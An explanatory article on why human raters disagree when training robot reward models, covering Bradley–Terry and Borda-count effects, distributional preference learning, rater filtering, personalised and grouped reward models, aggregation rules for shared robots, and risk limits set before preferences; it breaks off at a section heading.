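In an earlier study with 12 other participants, Lyu and colleagues also found that people work out their criteria as they go. One man at first thought the robot must not knock the can over, because it couldn't pick up a fallen can. After seeing it do so, he changed how much collisions mattered to him. If he had seen an early pair again at the end, he might have answered differently without making a mistake either time. A few varied practice clips before the real ones would reduce this inconsistency.

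The study can't show which part of FARPLS made people more consistent, because the two groups differed in several ways. The extra features gave people new evidence, suggested criteria and changed the order of the pairs. People using FARPLS also took about 31 minutes, compared with 22.5 in the other group, and the extra time may itself have made their answers more consistent. FARPLS also showed praise when people repeated an earlier answer and a suggestion to take a break when they didn't, which may have made them try harder to remember their earlier answers.

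Highlighting can also make raters agree for a bad reason. FARPLS draws a graph of whichever feature makes a trajectory most unusual. If that feature is path length, Anna and Ben may both choose the shorter path because the graph made length seem important, although neither would normally care about it. An experimenter could test this by choosing at random which feature to highlight for each rater. If raters' choices follow the highlighting, some of the agreement among raters who see the same highlight comes from the interface.

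Chen and Zhang warn that too much context can exhaust people's attention. FARPLS users showed little sign of this. They rated the task about as mentally demanding as the other group did, and their average rating for how overwhelming the extra information was came to 3.1 out of 7. But a display with four camera views and several force graphs could be harder to follow. If it overloads raters, they should contradict themselves more and get more control items wrong.

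Lyu and colleagues did not measure whether FARPLS made people agree more with each other, so their results don't show how much disagreement came from overlooked details. None of the robot studies described above has all four groups of the crossed design, although other studies may. Researchers could adapt FARPLS to this design by making four versions, one for each combination of having or lacking the additional evidence and having or lacking a written definition. The order of the pairs and the messages would stay the same in all four.

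### Agreeing on the wrong thing

An operational definition of gentleness can make raters agree without making them better judges of it. Their ratings may become more reliable, meaning more consistent, but they are valid only if they measure the quality the researcher had in mind.

In *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023), six pairs of researchers started from the same short definitions of appropriateness, information content and "humanlikeness". Each pair then wrote its own guidelines for rating chatbot replies from 1 to 5. Two of the pairs rated 50 replies, discussed their differences and rated the same replies again until their average weighted kappa was above 0.7. Their agreement dropped on 50 new replies, and they had to discuss those as well. This suggests that some of the earlier agreement applied only to the replies they had already discussed, so a definition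 of gentleness also needs testing on handovers that its writers haven't seen.

In these rounds, researchers agreed more with their own partner than with members of the other pair on all three qualities. The other four pairs rated new replies each time and never reached 0.7. Crowd workers then applied each pair's guidelines to 400 replies. These are the average kappas for the guidelines from those four pairs:

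| Quality | Workers with the same guidelines | Workers with different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Information content | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The guidelines made little difference to appropriateness, perhaps because people already had similar ideas about it. For humanlikeness, two pairs decided to judge each reply on its own, so a chatbot that copied the previous message word for word could get a high score. The other two pairs considered the conversation and marked such copying down. Both rules fit the original definition of humanlikeness, which was the extent to which a human could have produced the reply.

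One laboratory might define a gentle robot handover by the force needed to free the cup, and another by the speed of the arm. Each could report 90% agreement among its own raters, yet the two could rank the same robots in opposite orders. To test for this, an experimenter can have two teams write definitions independently and give each definition to a separate group of raters. If raters agree within the groups but not between them, the definitions can't both be good measures of the same quality. To choose between them, the experimenter needs a check that neither definition mentions, such as whether the people who took the cups would want the same robot to serve them again.

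A definition can also lower disagreement by making nearly every answer the same. If a lenient definition makes 95% of answers "gentle", two raters answering at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of handovers. The 10% disagreement in the worked example would then be no better than chance. If half of the answers were "gentle", random raters would disagree on 50% of handovers, and 10% disagreement would give a kappa of 1 − 0.10/0.50, or 0.8. The experimenter should choose handovers so that about half meet the definition, and report kappa as well as the percentages.

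### How many raters?

Small experiments can produce misleading patterns. Lee and colleagues estimated that a kappa based on 50 items could be off by about 0.1 in either direction, and one based on 400 items by about 0.05. In the worked example, the evidence lowered disagreement by 7 points when raters had only the bare word. If each group had two raters and 100 handovers, the standard error of that difference would be about 6.5 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

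Adding handovers makes the figures more precise, but it doesn't correct the bias when one group happens to include an unusual rater, like rater 4 in SocNav2. Suppose ordinary raters disagree with each other on 10% of handovers, and one unusual rater disagrees with each of them on 40%. In a group of four, that rater belongs to three of the six pairs, so average disagreement rises from 10% to 25%. An experimenter could mistake this 15-point difference for an effect of the evidence or the definition. In a group of 20, the unusual rater belongs to only 19 of the 190 pairs, and the average rises to 13%. Four groups of that size require 80 raters.

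## What does a reward model learn from raters who disagree?

Better evidence and a clearer question can remove some disagreement, but training usually proceeds with whatever disagreement remains. Most reward models give each behaviour a single score, so they combine the preferences of raters who want different things into one ranking.

Suppose a robot can hand someone a cup quickly or slowly. For 55% of people, the fast handover is slightly better, but for the other 45% it is much worse, perhaps because it startles them. The table shows how much each group benefits, on a scale from 0 to 1.

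| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of people | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 45% of people | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.945 |

Each rater compares the two handovers once and picks the one that suits them better, so 55 of every 100 labels favour the fast one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the scores that best fit these labels differ by the logarithm of the odds:

s(fast) − s(slow) = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

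The fast handover gets the higher score, although the slow one is far better on average. A label shows which handover a rater prefers but not by how much, so someone who gains 0.1 from the fast handover counts as much as someone who loses 1.0. The fast handover leads by only 0.20, but a robot that maximises its score will use it every time unless another part of the score outweighs that lead.

A trainer could reasonably believe that each person should have one vote, rather than that the average benefit should be as high as possible, and then the fast handover is the right result. Siththaranjan and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a chatbot stops telling students about grants because most of its users are too rich to need them. They add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. But a trainer who sees only the scores won't know that there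 was a choice between these standards.

### The same labels from people who hardly care

Now suppose that everyone has the same standard and almost no preference, so each rater picks the fast handover with a probability of 55% in every comparison. The labels again split 55 to 45 and the fast handover again leads by 0.20, but this time using the fast handover harms nobody.

Comparing raters with each other can't tell these two populations apart, but asking the same person twice can.

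| | Split population | Nearly indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the fast handover | 55% | 55% |
| Lead of the fast handover | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two raters agree | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| A rater repeats their own answer | 100% | 50.5% |

In such an extreme case, a few repeats are enough. If ten raters judge the pair again after forgetting their first answers, and all ten answer as before, they are very unlikely to be nearly indifferent. Ten nearly indifferent raters would all repeat their answers only about 0.1% of the time (0.505¹⁰).

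Real raters will often fall between these extremes. People who gain only 0.1 from the fast handover may answer inconsistently, while people it startles probably won't. If the majority chose the fast handover less than about 91% of the time and the minority never did, it would get fewer than half of the labels (0.55 × 0.91 ≈ 0.50), and the reward model would rank the slow handover first. Inconsistency can therefore indicate how much people care, and a trainer who coached the majority to answer more consistently could reverse the ranking.

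Repeats don't show how strong a steady preference is, though. Suppose the slow handover is worth nothing to the 55%, while the 45% only slightly prefer it:

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of people | 1.0 | 0 |
| 45% of people | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.955 | 0.45 |

If both groups answer consistently, every label and every repeat will be the same as in the original split population, even though the fast handover is now far better on average. No training method can rank the handovers correctly in both cases, because the data are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general version of this result, which holds even with unlimited comparisons.

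Numerical ratings avoid the problem in principle. If raters report their benefit on a common scale, a model trained to minimise squared error will learn their average benefit. But people use sliders differently, so real ratings may not share a scale.

### How other clips change the ranking

Training sets usually contain many behaviours. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when hidden context affects the labels, ordinary Bradley–Terry training ranks behaviours by their Borda count, a score also used in voting. A behaviour's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

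Suppose the trainer adds a third handover that is slow and pauses halfway. Everyone finds it slightly worse than the slow handover without a pause, but the 45% still prefer it to the fast one.

| | Against fast | Against slow | Against slow with a pause | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Slow | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% |
| Slow with a pause | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% |

The slow handover now ranks first, although no rater has changed their mind. The best-fitting scores put it about 0.53 ahead of the fast one, so the reward model predicts that 63% of raters will choose slow over fast, but still only 45% do.

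This happens because the best-fitting scores predict the same total wins for each behaviour as raters gave it, even when they mispredict individual pairs. The fast handover won 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 of its two contests, and the fitted scores predict 0.37 + 0.73 = 1.10. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the behaviour with the most actual wins gets the highest score.

The slow handover moved ahead because it beats a worse version of itself every time. If the trainer had instead added a fast handover with a pause, the original fast handover would have gained these wins. The ranking of two contested behaviours therefore depends partly on which other clips are in the training set.

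In this example, the ranking produced with the extra clip happened to match the ranking by average benefit, but the two could just as easily have differed. If the 55% had cared a lot about speed and the 45% had hardly cared, the fast handover would have had both majority support and the higher average benefit, but the same labels would still have put the slow one first.

Another way to calculate the Borda count is to replace each person's benefit with the behaviour's position in that person's ranking, and then average the positions. This loses how strongly people feel, so a handover that someone ranks last counts the same whether it mildly annoys them or frightens them.

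The Borda ranking does match average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every behaviour, for example when raters share one standard and waver equally about every behaviour. The split population does not meet this condition, because people's benefit from the fast handover has a standard deviation of 0.50, compared with 0.05 for the slow one.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 55% falsely claimed to prefer the handover with the pause to the one without, the slow handover's count would fall from 72.5% to 45% and the fast one would win with 55%. A crowd worker who sees random pairs is unlikely to attempt this, but employees might if they are training a robot they will have to work beside.

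The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair is equally likely to come up. Robot trainers often choose pairs deliberately so that they need fewer labels, so the result may hold only roughly for them. For example, Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a range of plausible reward models and ask about the pair whose answer should narrow the range most. They calculate the expected narrowing as the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the right reward model were known.

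Once every plausible model predicts a 55–45 split for the two handovers, both uncertainties are 0.99 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit), so the expected gain is zero. The program would then move on to other pairs without anyone finding out why people were split.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each behaviour a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is:

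P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. A second version replaces the bell curve with a learned probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent a behaviour that some people love and others hate.

A reward model needs comparisons with other behaviours to estimate the spread, because many combinations of means and standard deviations predict the same 55% split on a single pair. If a handover loses to mediocre alternatives about as often as to excellent ones, a wide spread explains those results better than a middling score does.

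Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number half the time and nothing otherwise. Option 0.9 is therefore worth more on average than option 0.7, but its Borda count is only 0.5, compared with 0.8 for option 0.7. Ordinary training followed the Borda count and undervalued the contested options. The distributional method correctly gave them a wide spread of possible values.

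The method also produces a summary figure, r², which is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between behaviours. Hidden context accounts for the rest. For the two handovers, the variance between the average benefits is 0.039 and the average variance between people is 0.125, so:

r² = 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.125) ≈ 0.24

About three-quarters of the variation therefore depends on who receives the cup. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured r² on chatbot answers, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. With the other version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but their figures for the same labels differed so much that r² is useful only for comparisons within one version.

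A low r² also doesn't show why the labels conflict. Hidden context includes random error, so raters who answer inconsistently can widen the spread, as can lasting disagreement between groups. To distinguish the two causes, a trainer would need the same raters to label the same items again.

A robot can use the spread to avoid behaviour that some people strongly dislike. If it judges each handover by the bottom 1% of its range, the fast one scores 0 and the slow one 0.9, so it chooses the slow one. In the chatbot study, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. Judging answers by the bottom 1% of the more flexible version's range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. But for a robot, this rule would let very small groups veto a behaviour. The fast handover would still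 score 0 if only 2% of people disliked it.

### Losing track of who answered

The distributional method treats the scores of two behaviours as independent draws, but a rater judges both with the same tastes. As a result, the true distributions for the two handovers fit the labels poorly. Raters chose the fast handover 55% of the time, but drawing each handover's benefit independently from its true distribution would favour the fast one only 43% of the time, counting ties as half. Bell curves with the true means and standard deviations would favour it only 21% of the time. To predict more than 50%, the bell-curve version has to give the fast handover the higher mean, which is the same mistake that ordinary training makes. The trainer could then detect the problem only from the spread of the scores.

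In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) criticise the method for losing "persistent annotator identity" and show that this matters when behaviour has several steps. They mention that people may want a robot to hand them things on the side of their dominant hand. Suppose a robot hands cups to equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed people. It first stops on one side of the person, then turns the cup's handle to one side. Each step is worth 1 to the people it suits and 0 to the others.

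| | Left-handed people | Right-handed people |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the left | 1 | 0 |
| Turn the handle left | 1 | 0 |
| Turn the handle right | 0 | 1 |

If the robot stops on the left and turns the handle left, left-handed people give the two steps a total score of 2 and right-handed people give them 0. If it stops on the left and turns the handle right, everyone gives a total of 1. But in both sequences, half of the people score each step 1 and the other half score it 0. A model that stores only the distribution of scores for each step can't distinguish the sequence that favours left-handed people from the one that treats both groups equally.

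Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this isn't a problem when the system makes a single choice, such as which reply a chatbot should give. A trainer could try to avoid it by scoring whole handovers instead of steps, but step-by-step scores help a robot learn which part of a movement to change, so robot trainers often rely on them. Another option is to store the rater's identity with every label, as StARS does, but many datasets don't include rater identities.

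### Removing dissent before training

Many trainers combine several answers about a pair into one majority label. This exaggerates small majorities. Suppose a training set has many pairs like the fast and slow handovers, and a different panel votes on each:

| Raters per pair | Majority labels for fast | Lead of fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 57% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.38 |
| 101 | 84% | 1.7 |

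Hiring more raters, which would normally make labels more reliable, here makes the reward model more confident about a preference that almost half of the population doesn't share.

Real labels show something similar, though for chatbots rather than robots. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual answers behind two datasets that had previously been published only with combined labels. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers examined samples of these disagreements and traced most of them to things like length, format or an underspecified request rather than to annotators' mistakes.

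The researchers then trained reward models. One learned from combined labels to predict scores on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two replies differed on average by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred different replies, and 0.86 when most called a tie. The model therefore treated contested pairs more like clear wins than like ties. Bradley–Terry models also failed to separate contested pairs from agreed ones, even when trained on every individual answer.

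Other trainers remove dissenting people or disputed items. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, for example, cut their raters from 34 to 22 when they filtered the ratings in SocNavData2026, their dataset of robot journeys. They report discarding 8 people for inconsistency (a weighted kappa below 0.1) and 6 for straying too far from the average opinion (below 0.2). That adds up to 14 people rather than 12, probably because two failed both tests, but they don't explain the difference.

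If so, 26 raters passed the consistency test and 4 of them, or 15%, were excluded only because they disagreed with the average. The researchers argue that removing erratic and atypical ratings makes the data more reliable and representative. They set a low bar for consistency because five repeated questions are too few to justify a strict one. A rater whose answers barely match the group's may have misread the slider, but the filter also removes people with unusual standards.

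A filter like this can also remove the majority. Suppose the raters in the handover example gave each handover a score equal to its benefit to them. The average score would be 0.55 for fast and 0.945 for slow. On these two items, weighted kappa with the average would be −0.24 for someone in the 55% group and 0.56 for someone in the 45% group, so a limit of 0.2 would remove the 55% group. Such an extreme result is less likely with the 15 control questions the researchers used.

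Their trained model's scores correlate at 0.80 with human scores on journeys it hadn't seen. Those human scores also come from the 22 remaining raters, so this figure doesn't measure how well the model predicts the raters they removed.

Che, Lian and colleagues (2026) filtered both raters and items in *RobotEQ-Video*. Students judged whether a robot's possible actions would be appropriate in situations shown in short videos. The researchers first tested candidates on 20 samples and removed everyone whose agreement with the others was below the group's average, a rule that removes someone from almost any group, however well its members agree. Eight annotators remained, and four of them judged each video. The researchers kept only the actions on which the annotators strongly agreed.

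Che and colleagues report more than 100,000 human annotations and about 16,000 final labels. At four answers per action, 100,000 annotations would cover 25,000 actions, so they may have excluded about a third, unless some annotations served another purpose. Annotators still disagreed about some of the actions that remained. On the real videos, people matched the majority label 91.5% of the time but individual annotators only 83.1%. The paper scores AI models against individual answers as well as majority labels, which preserves some of this disagreement, but only for the actions that were kept.

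Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed ambiguous pairs from an existing dataset of driving choices for *DriveJudge*, a program that scores automated driving. This cut the training set from 4,564 pairs to 3,597 and the test set from 1,166 to 862. An AI model had made the original test labels and people had checked them, so the number of removed pairs doesn't measure how often raters disagreed.

Sun and colleagues make a good case for removing these pairs. In many of them, both paths were safe, and the car either crept forward or stayed still. Labelling one path as better is then arbitrary. Such a label penalises a good program for guessing wrong in a test, and it may teach a program an unstable pattern in training.

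Their argument works for the nearly indifferent population in the handover example, where dropping the pair would lose almost nothing. In the split population, dropping it would delete the only evidence that the fast handover is much worse for 45% of people. A rule that keeps only clear cases would drop the pair in both populations, because neither handover has a clear advantage in the labels.

Filtering also makes test results look better. One version of DriveJudge chose the preferred path in 80.6% of the remaining test pairs. If it had done no better than guessing on the 304 removed pairs, its accuracy on the full set would have been about 73%.

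### Simulated disagreement

Researchers often use simulated raters to test whether a training method can cope with disagreement, because simulated raters are cheap and the right answer is known. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) generated 100 raters for each of several simulated tasks, such as walking and handling objects. All the raters calculated their answers from the same true reward.

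These annotators differed in how randomly they chose, how likely they were to reverse an answer by mistake (up to 20%), how close two clips had to be to count as equal, and how short-sighted they were. The most short-sighted gave most of their weight to roughly the last five steps of a clip, which is the closest any of them came to having a different standard. None of them wanted the robot to do a different task or disliked a movement that the others liked.

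Xue and colleagues stabilise the reward model by keeping its internal description of every behaviour close to one fixed distribution, which narrows the range of its scores. They also combine several reward models, giving more weight to those whose predictions are more certain. They compared the robot's performance with that of a robot trained by a perfect annotator, and found that their method recovered much of the performance lost with imperfect annotators.

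This is good evidence that the method works despite rater errors. When there is a single true reward, raters who dissent are mostly mistaken, so suppressing their dissent brings the robot closer to the right answer. But the same test can't show whether a method works when raters want different things. In the handover example, no single annotator, however accurate, could represent both groups, and a method that treated the 45% as noise would make the robot more likely to startle them.

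## How can a robot be trained when the disagreement remains?

A trainer who doesn't want to treat minority ratings as noise has several alternatives. The right one depends on why the raters disagree, and each has a drawback.

| Cause | What the trainer can do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Show raters the missing view or force reading | More sensors and slower rating |
| Inconsistency | Repeat items and average the answers | More labels per clip |
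| Underspecified criterion | Ask about separate attributes, or write a rule | Someone has to choose the attributes and limits |
| Differing standards, one person served | Adapt to that person | Labels from every user, and more behaviours to test |
| Differing standards, several people served | Choose a rule for combining their preferences | Some people get a robot they like less |
| Differing tolerance of risk | Fix limits before learning preferences | Some popular behaviour is forbidden |

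### Separate controls instead of one word

Suppose Anna and Ben disagree about which robot walks more "naturally" because Anna means smoothly and Ben means like a person. A trainer can ask about the two qualities separately and then give the robot a control for each. AlignDiff, which Dong and colleagues built for the Walker robot, takes this approach.

The method starts with the crowd workers' comparisons, each of which covers one quality. From these, a model learns to score each quality in a clip from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest), using the Bradley–Terry formula separately for each. It scores whole clips because a single moment doesn't show how long a stride is. Dong and colleagues then use the model to score a large collection of recorded movements.

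A second model learns from the scored recordings to plan the robot's movements. It is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes the noise step by step until a usable plan remains. The user gives it a target strength for each quality and a list of qualities to ignore. The list is necessary because a target of 0 means "as little as possible", so it can't mark a quality as unimportant. During training, the program hides some qualities at random so that the model learns to plan with any combination of them.

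Suppose Anna asks for a speed of 0.8 and a torso height of 0.3 and doesn't care about the rest. The diffusion model produces several plans, and the scoring model picks the one closest to her request:

plan A (speed 0.7, height 0.3): (0.8 − 0.7)² + (0.3 − 0.3)² = 0.01

plan B (speed 0.8, height 0.6): (0.8 − 0.8)² + (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09

The robot takes the first step of plan A and then plans again. Ben can ask for a different speed without anyone retraining the robot.

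When people sorted clips that AlignDiff made at low, medium and high settings, they got the intended order 85% of the time on average, compared with 25% for the best of three other methods. All of this was in simulation. AlignDiff also plans slowly because it removes noise in many steps.

Separate controls don't settle disagreements about what each control means. All users share one scoring model, so a humanness of 0.9 means whatever the crowd workers as a group tended to call human. If Anna thinks a limp is human and Ben doesn't, one of them will get the wrong walk. A trainer should therefore check how well raters agree on each control and try to split any they still disagree about.

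*PersonaDrive* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) splits driving style in this way, using one scale for urgency and another for comfort, with three levels each. A paramedic with a critical patient and a firefighter on the way to a fire, for example, are both in a hurry, but only the paramedic needs a smooth ride. Thirteen people tried to match simulated drives and passengers' requests to the nine combinations. They were right 85.7% of the time, though only 67.4% for a relaxed, very smooth ride. People can evidently tell the two scales apart. But a language model had chosen the settings for the drives, so the result doesn't show that real passengers would want those settings.

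When a trainer needs a pass or a fail instead of a scale, a written rule works better. The people who write it decide whose standard the robot follows. For a hospital robot, patients and nurses should decide which features count and what the limits are, because they live with the result. Engineers should check that the robot's sensors can measure those features. If the research team writes the rule alone, its standard can end up in the raters' instructions without anyone noticing.

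### Adapting to one person

A robot that serves one person can follow that person's preferences rather than a compromise between Anna's and Ben's, but it needs to learn them without asking for hundreds of labels.

If the preference is about how much of something the user wants, a single control may be enough. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz et al., 2026) trained a simulated arm to wipe a table from 30 demonstrations at five heights, where a lower height means more pressure. A program reduces each demonstration to one number and is trained to make the gap between two numbers proportional to the difference between the movements. The middle of the scale should therefore produce a pressure about midway between the lightest and the firmest. People only have to label the two ends, such as "gentle" and "firm".

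The user then makes a request in ordinary words, and a language model turns it into a number. If the user asks for slightly more pressure, the model is instructed to move the number 10–20% of the way along the scale. Anna and Ben therefore don't have to agree on what counts as gentle, because each can keep saying "a bit gentler" until satisfied.

The method also worked on a real arm that folded a T-shirt with a human operator, where the control set how tightly to stretch the cloth. It matched the requested style more closely than a robot that had the same two labels but responded directly to language. But the requests came from another language model, not from users. Each robot also had only one control, and someone who wants a firm but slow wipe would need two.

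Other preferences don't correspond to an obvious control, so the robot has to learn them from examples. One person may not provide enough labels, and testing a separate control program for every user is expensive. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of powered leg exoskeletons, which require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for medical use in the United States.

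One solution is to train a few robots, each for a group of people with similar preferences. Users label clips "good" or "bad". The training algorithm starts with a chosen number of reward models. It assigns each user to the model that best predicts their labels, retrains each model on its users' labels, and repeats these two steps. Finally, it trains one control program per group.

Choosing between existing groups takes far fewer labels than training a model from scratch. Suppose Ben labels five handovers. The first group's model gives each of his answers a probability of 0.8, and the second group's gives each 0.4. The probabilities of all five answers are:

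first group: 0.8⁵ = 0.328

second group: 0.4⁵ = 0.010

If the groups were equally likely beforehand, the chance that Ben belongs to the first is 0.328 / (0.328 + 0.010), or about 97%.

Kim and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking and hopping robots with 30 simulated users, who labelled 50 or 100 clips each. When the labels had no errors, dividing users into three or five groups served them better than one shared robot or a separate robot for each user, both on average and for the worst-off 30%. This largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

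A small group can still give its model too little data, so the program also lets each model learn a little from other groups' labels. For one two-legged robot, removing this sharing lowered the average score of the worst-off 30% from 0.48 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These simulated users wanted different things, unlike those of Xue and colleagues. But for each robot, they all cared about the same three qualities, such as stability and saving energy, in different proportions. They also had the same threshold for "good", so none was stricter than the others. A real user may care about something that no one else in their group does, and would then get a robot that suits them only roughly.

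In *CRED* (2026), real people chose between pairs of robot movements, and the researchers ran the learned preferences on physical robots. However, the study seems to have told participants what to prefer, such as not carrying things over electronics, so it could test whether the robot had learned the right preference but not whether it could serve people who want different things.

People also have to find teaching the robot tolerable. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) notes that earlier research mostly measured how accurately robots learned a preference, and it also examines how users experience the teaching. A slightly less accurate method might serve people better if they are willing to finish it.

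### Asking people for their reasons

A robot can learn more from a person's explanation than from a score. One person may object to the robot carrying warm food through a party because it could burn someone, while another may approve because they want the guests to eat. *GRACE* uses such reasons to predict how appropriate people will find household actions.

One method first predicts whether people would disagree about a scene. If it predicts agreement, it uses a language model's scores for the robot's possible actions. Otherwise, it also uses a person's explanation, which it reduces to seven topics, such as safety, crowding and whether people are busy. It marks each topic as neutral or as one of two opposites, and a neural network uses these labels to correct the language model's scores. The same network can also work in reverse, suggesting likely reasons for a person's scores.

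These are the results on MannersDB+ with GPT-4o as the language model:

| Prediction | Typical error, in points out of 5 | Correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| Corrected without explanations | 1.21 | 0.47 |
| Corrected with explanations | 1.09 | 0.57 |

The first row covers the whole dataset, while the other two cover only annotations with a usable explanation, so the effect of explanations is the difference between the last two rows. That comparison includes scenes that weren't disputed, so it doesn't show how much explanations help where people disagree.

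The raters also wrote their explanations about the same scores that the network had to predict. If Ben writes that the robot is dangerously close, he has nearly revealed his low score. A harder test would use his explanation of one scene to predict his scores for another. If that worked, the robot would have learned something lasting about what matters to him. StARS, which used raters' identities and no explanations, reached the same error and correlation on this dataset.

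Asking people for reasons takes their time, so a robot should ask only when they are likely to disagree. *GRACE* is not yet good at recognising these cases. Its best accuracy was 64% on the original MannersDB and 56% on MannersDB+, where guessing would give 50%. Human evaluators did no better than guessing. The researchers think the original dataset was easier because it has more raters per scene, which gives a better measure of disagreement. They had not yet tried the system on a robot.

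### One robot, several people

In a corridor, one movement has to serve everyone. Suppose a hospital robot often meets the same five people and can pass them at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres. A wider pass takes longer because the robot has to wait for space. The table shows how good each distance is for each person, from 0 to 10.

| | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three porters | 9 | 8 | 5 |
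| Visitor | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Nervous patient | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Votes as first choice | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Majority rule chooses 0.5 metres, the highest average is at 1.0 metre, and protecting the worst-off person means 1.5 metres.

Majority rule requires only each person's favourite, but it lets the porters gain one point while the patient loses two and the visitor five. Averaging takes the size of these effects into account, but it requires scores that are comparable between people, as does protecting the worst-off person. Protecting the worst-off person can also leave everyone else much worse off, since each porter loses three points compared with 1.0 metre.

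Kim and colleagues use a less extreme version of this last rule, which averages the scores of the worst-off 30%. With only five people, a hospital could average the two lowest scores. That gives 2 at 0.5 metres, 5.5 at 1.0 metre and 5 at 1.5 metres, so the robot would pass at 1.0 metre. So even people who agree to protect the worst-off must decide how many people to count as worst-off.

Kim and colleagues also use the geometric mean, known as Nash welfare, which multiplies the scores and takes the root. It penalises very low scores more than an ordinary average does. In the example it gives 4.7, 6.6 and 5.7, so 1.0 metre again scores highest.

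The robot can sometimes use different distances for different people. If it can recognise that the patient isn't in the corridor, it can pass the porters at 0.5 metres and keep 1.5 metres for when the patient is there. This helps everyone, but the robot has to identify people or their needs, which some of them may not want.

### Setting limits before learning preferences

Preferences shouldn't be able to outweigh every risk. If a reward model adds 3 points for a fast pass and subtracts 2 for a dangerous one, a robot that maximises the total will choose a fast, dangerous pass over a slow, safe one. A trainer can instead rule out every option above a fixed risk limit and use preferences only to choose among the rest.

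Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TEXEDO*, use this order for a humanoid robot that follows written instructions. Their system generates 32 possible movements and predicts how well the robot could carry out each one. It removes those that score 0.8 or less out of 1, then picks the remaining movement that best matches the instruction. They compared this with other ways of choosing in simulation:

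| How the system chooses | Movements completed | Match with instruction (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| First movement generated | 87.3% | 5.72 |
| Best match | 88.5% | 6.11 |
| Easiest to carry out | 99.0% | 4.92 |
| Limit first, then best match | 98.4% | 6.05 |

Setting a limit first prevented most failures and hardly reduced how well the robot's movements matched the instruction. Choosing only the easiest movement made the match worse than not choosing at all, because the robot tended to pick cautious movements that strayed from the instruction.

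This limit protects the robot from falling but doesn't protect people from the robot. If no movement passes, the system uses the one that seems easiest to carry out, which happened for 1.18% of instructions. A robot next to a person should stop instead. The limit also depends on the part of the system that predicts success. In tests, that part recognised 93% of the movements that would fail, so some of the remaining 7% might get past the limit.

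A fixed limit doesn't settle how much risk people should accept. If Anna tolerates a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting a cyclist and Ben only 1 in 50,000, someone still has to choose the number, just as someone had to choose the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066. But everyone can see the chosen limit and argue about it, and it stays the same however many raters prefer a dangerous movement.

### Labels that keep disagreement visible

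Trainers can also ask raters for every behaviour they would accept, rather than only their favourite. Suppose Anna would most like a robot to pass her at 1.0 metre and Ben at 1.6. If they list every acceptable distance, as the annotators of CoLT-Drive did with manoeuvres, Anna might accept 0.8 to 1.4 metres and Ben 1.2 to 2.0. A robot that passes at 1.3 metres satisfies both, so nobody has to decide whose preference matters more. If the ranges don't overlap, the trainer knows the conflict is real.

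In a comparison, raters should be able to answer "no preference", but the training data has to keep this answer separate. Dong and colleagues store "equal" as half a vote for each clip, which is a common method. If a reward model predicts that raters choose clip A with probability p, the penalty for ten such answers is:

10 × (−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)) = −5 ln p − 5 ln(1 − p)

Five votes for A and five for B produce the same penalty, so the model learns the same thing from indifference as from an even split, even though the raters reported which it was.

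It is therefore better to keep the full distribution of votes, such as six for the fast handover, three for the slow one and one "no preference", along with an anonymous code for each rater. This requires more raters per clip. If 70% of people prefer one behaviour, three raters will all give the same answer 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), which hides the disagreement. With 15 raters, this happens less than 1% of the time.

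### Do demonstrations avoid the problem?

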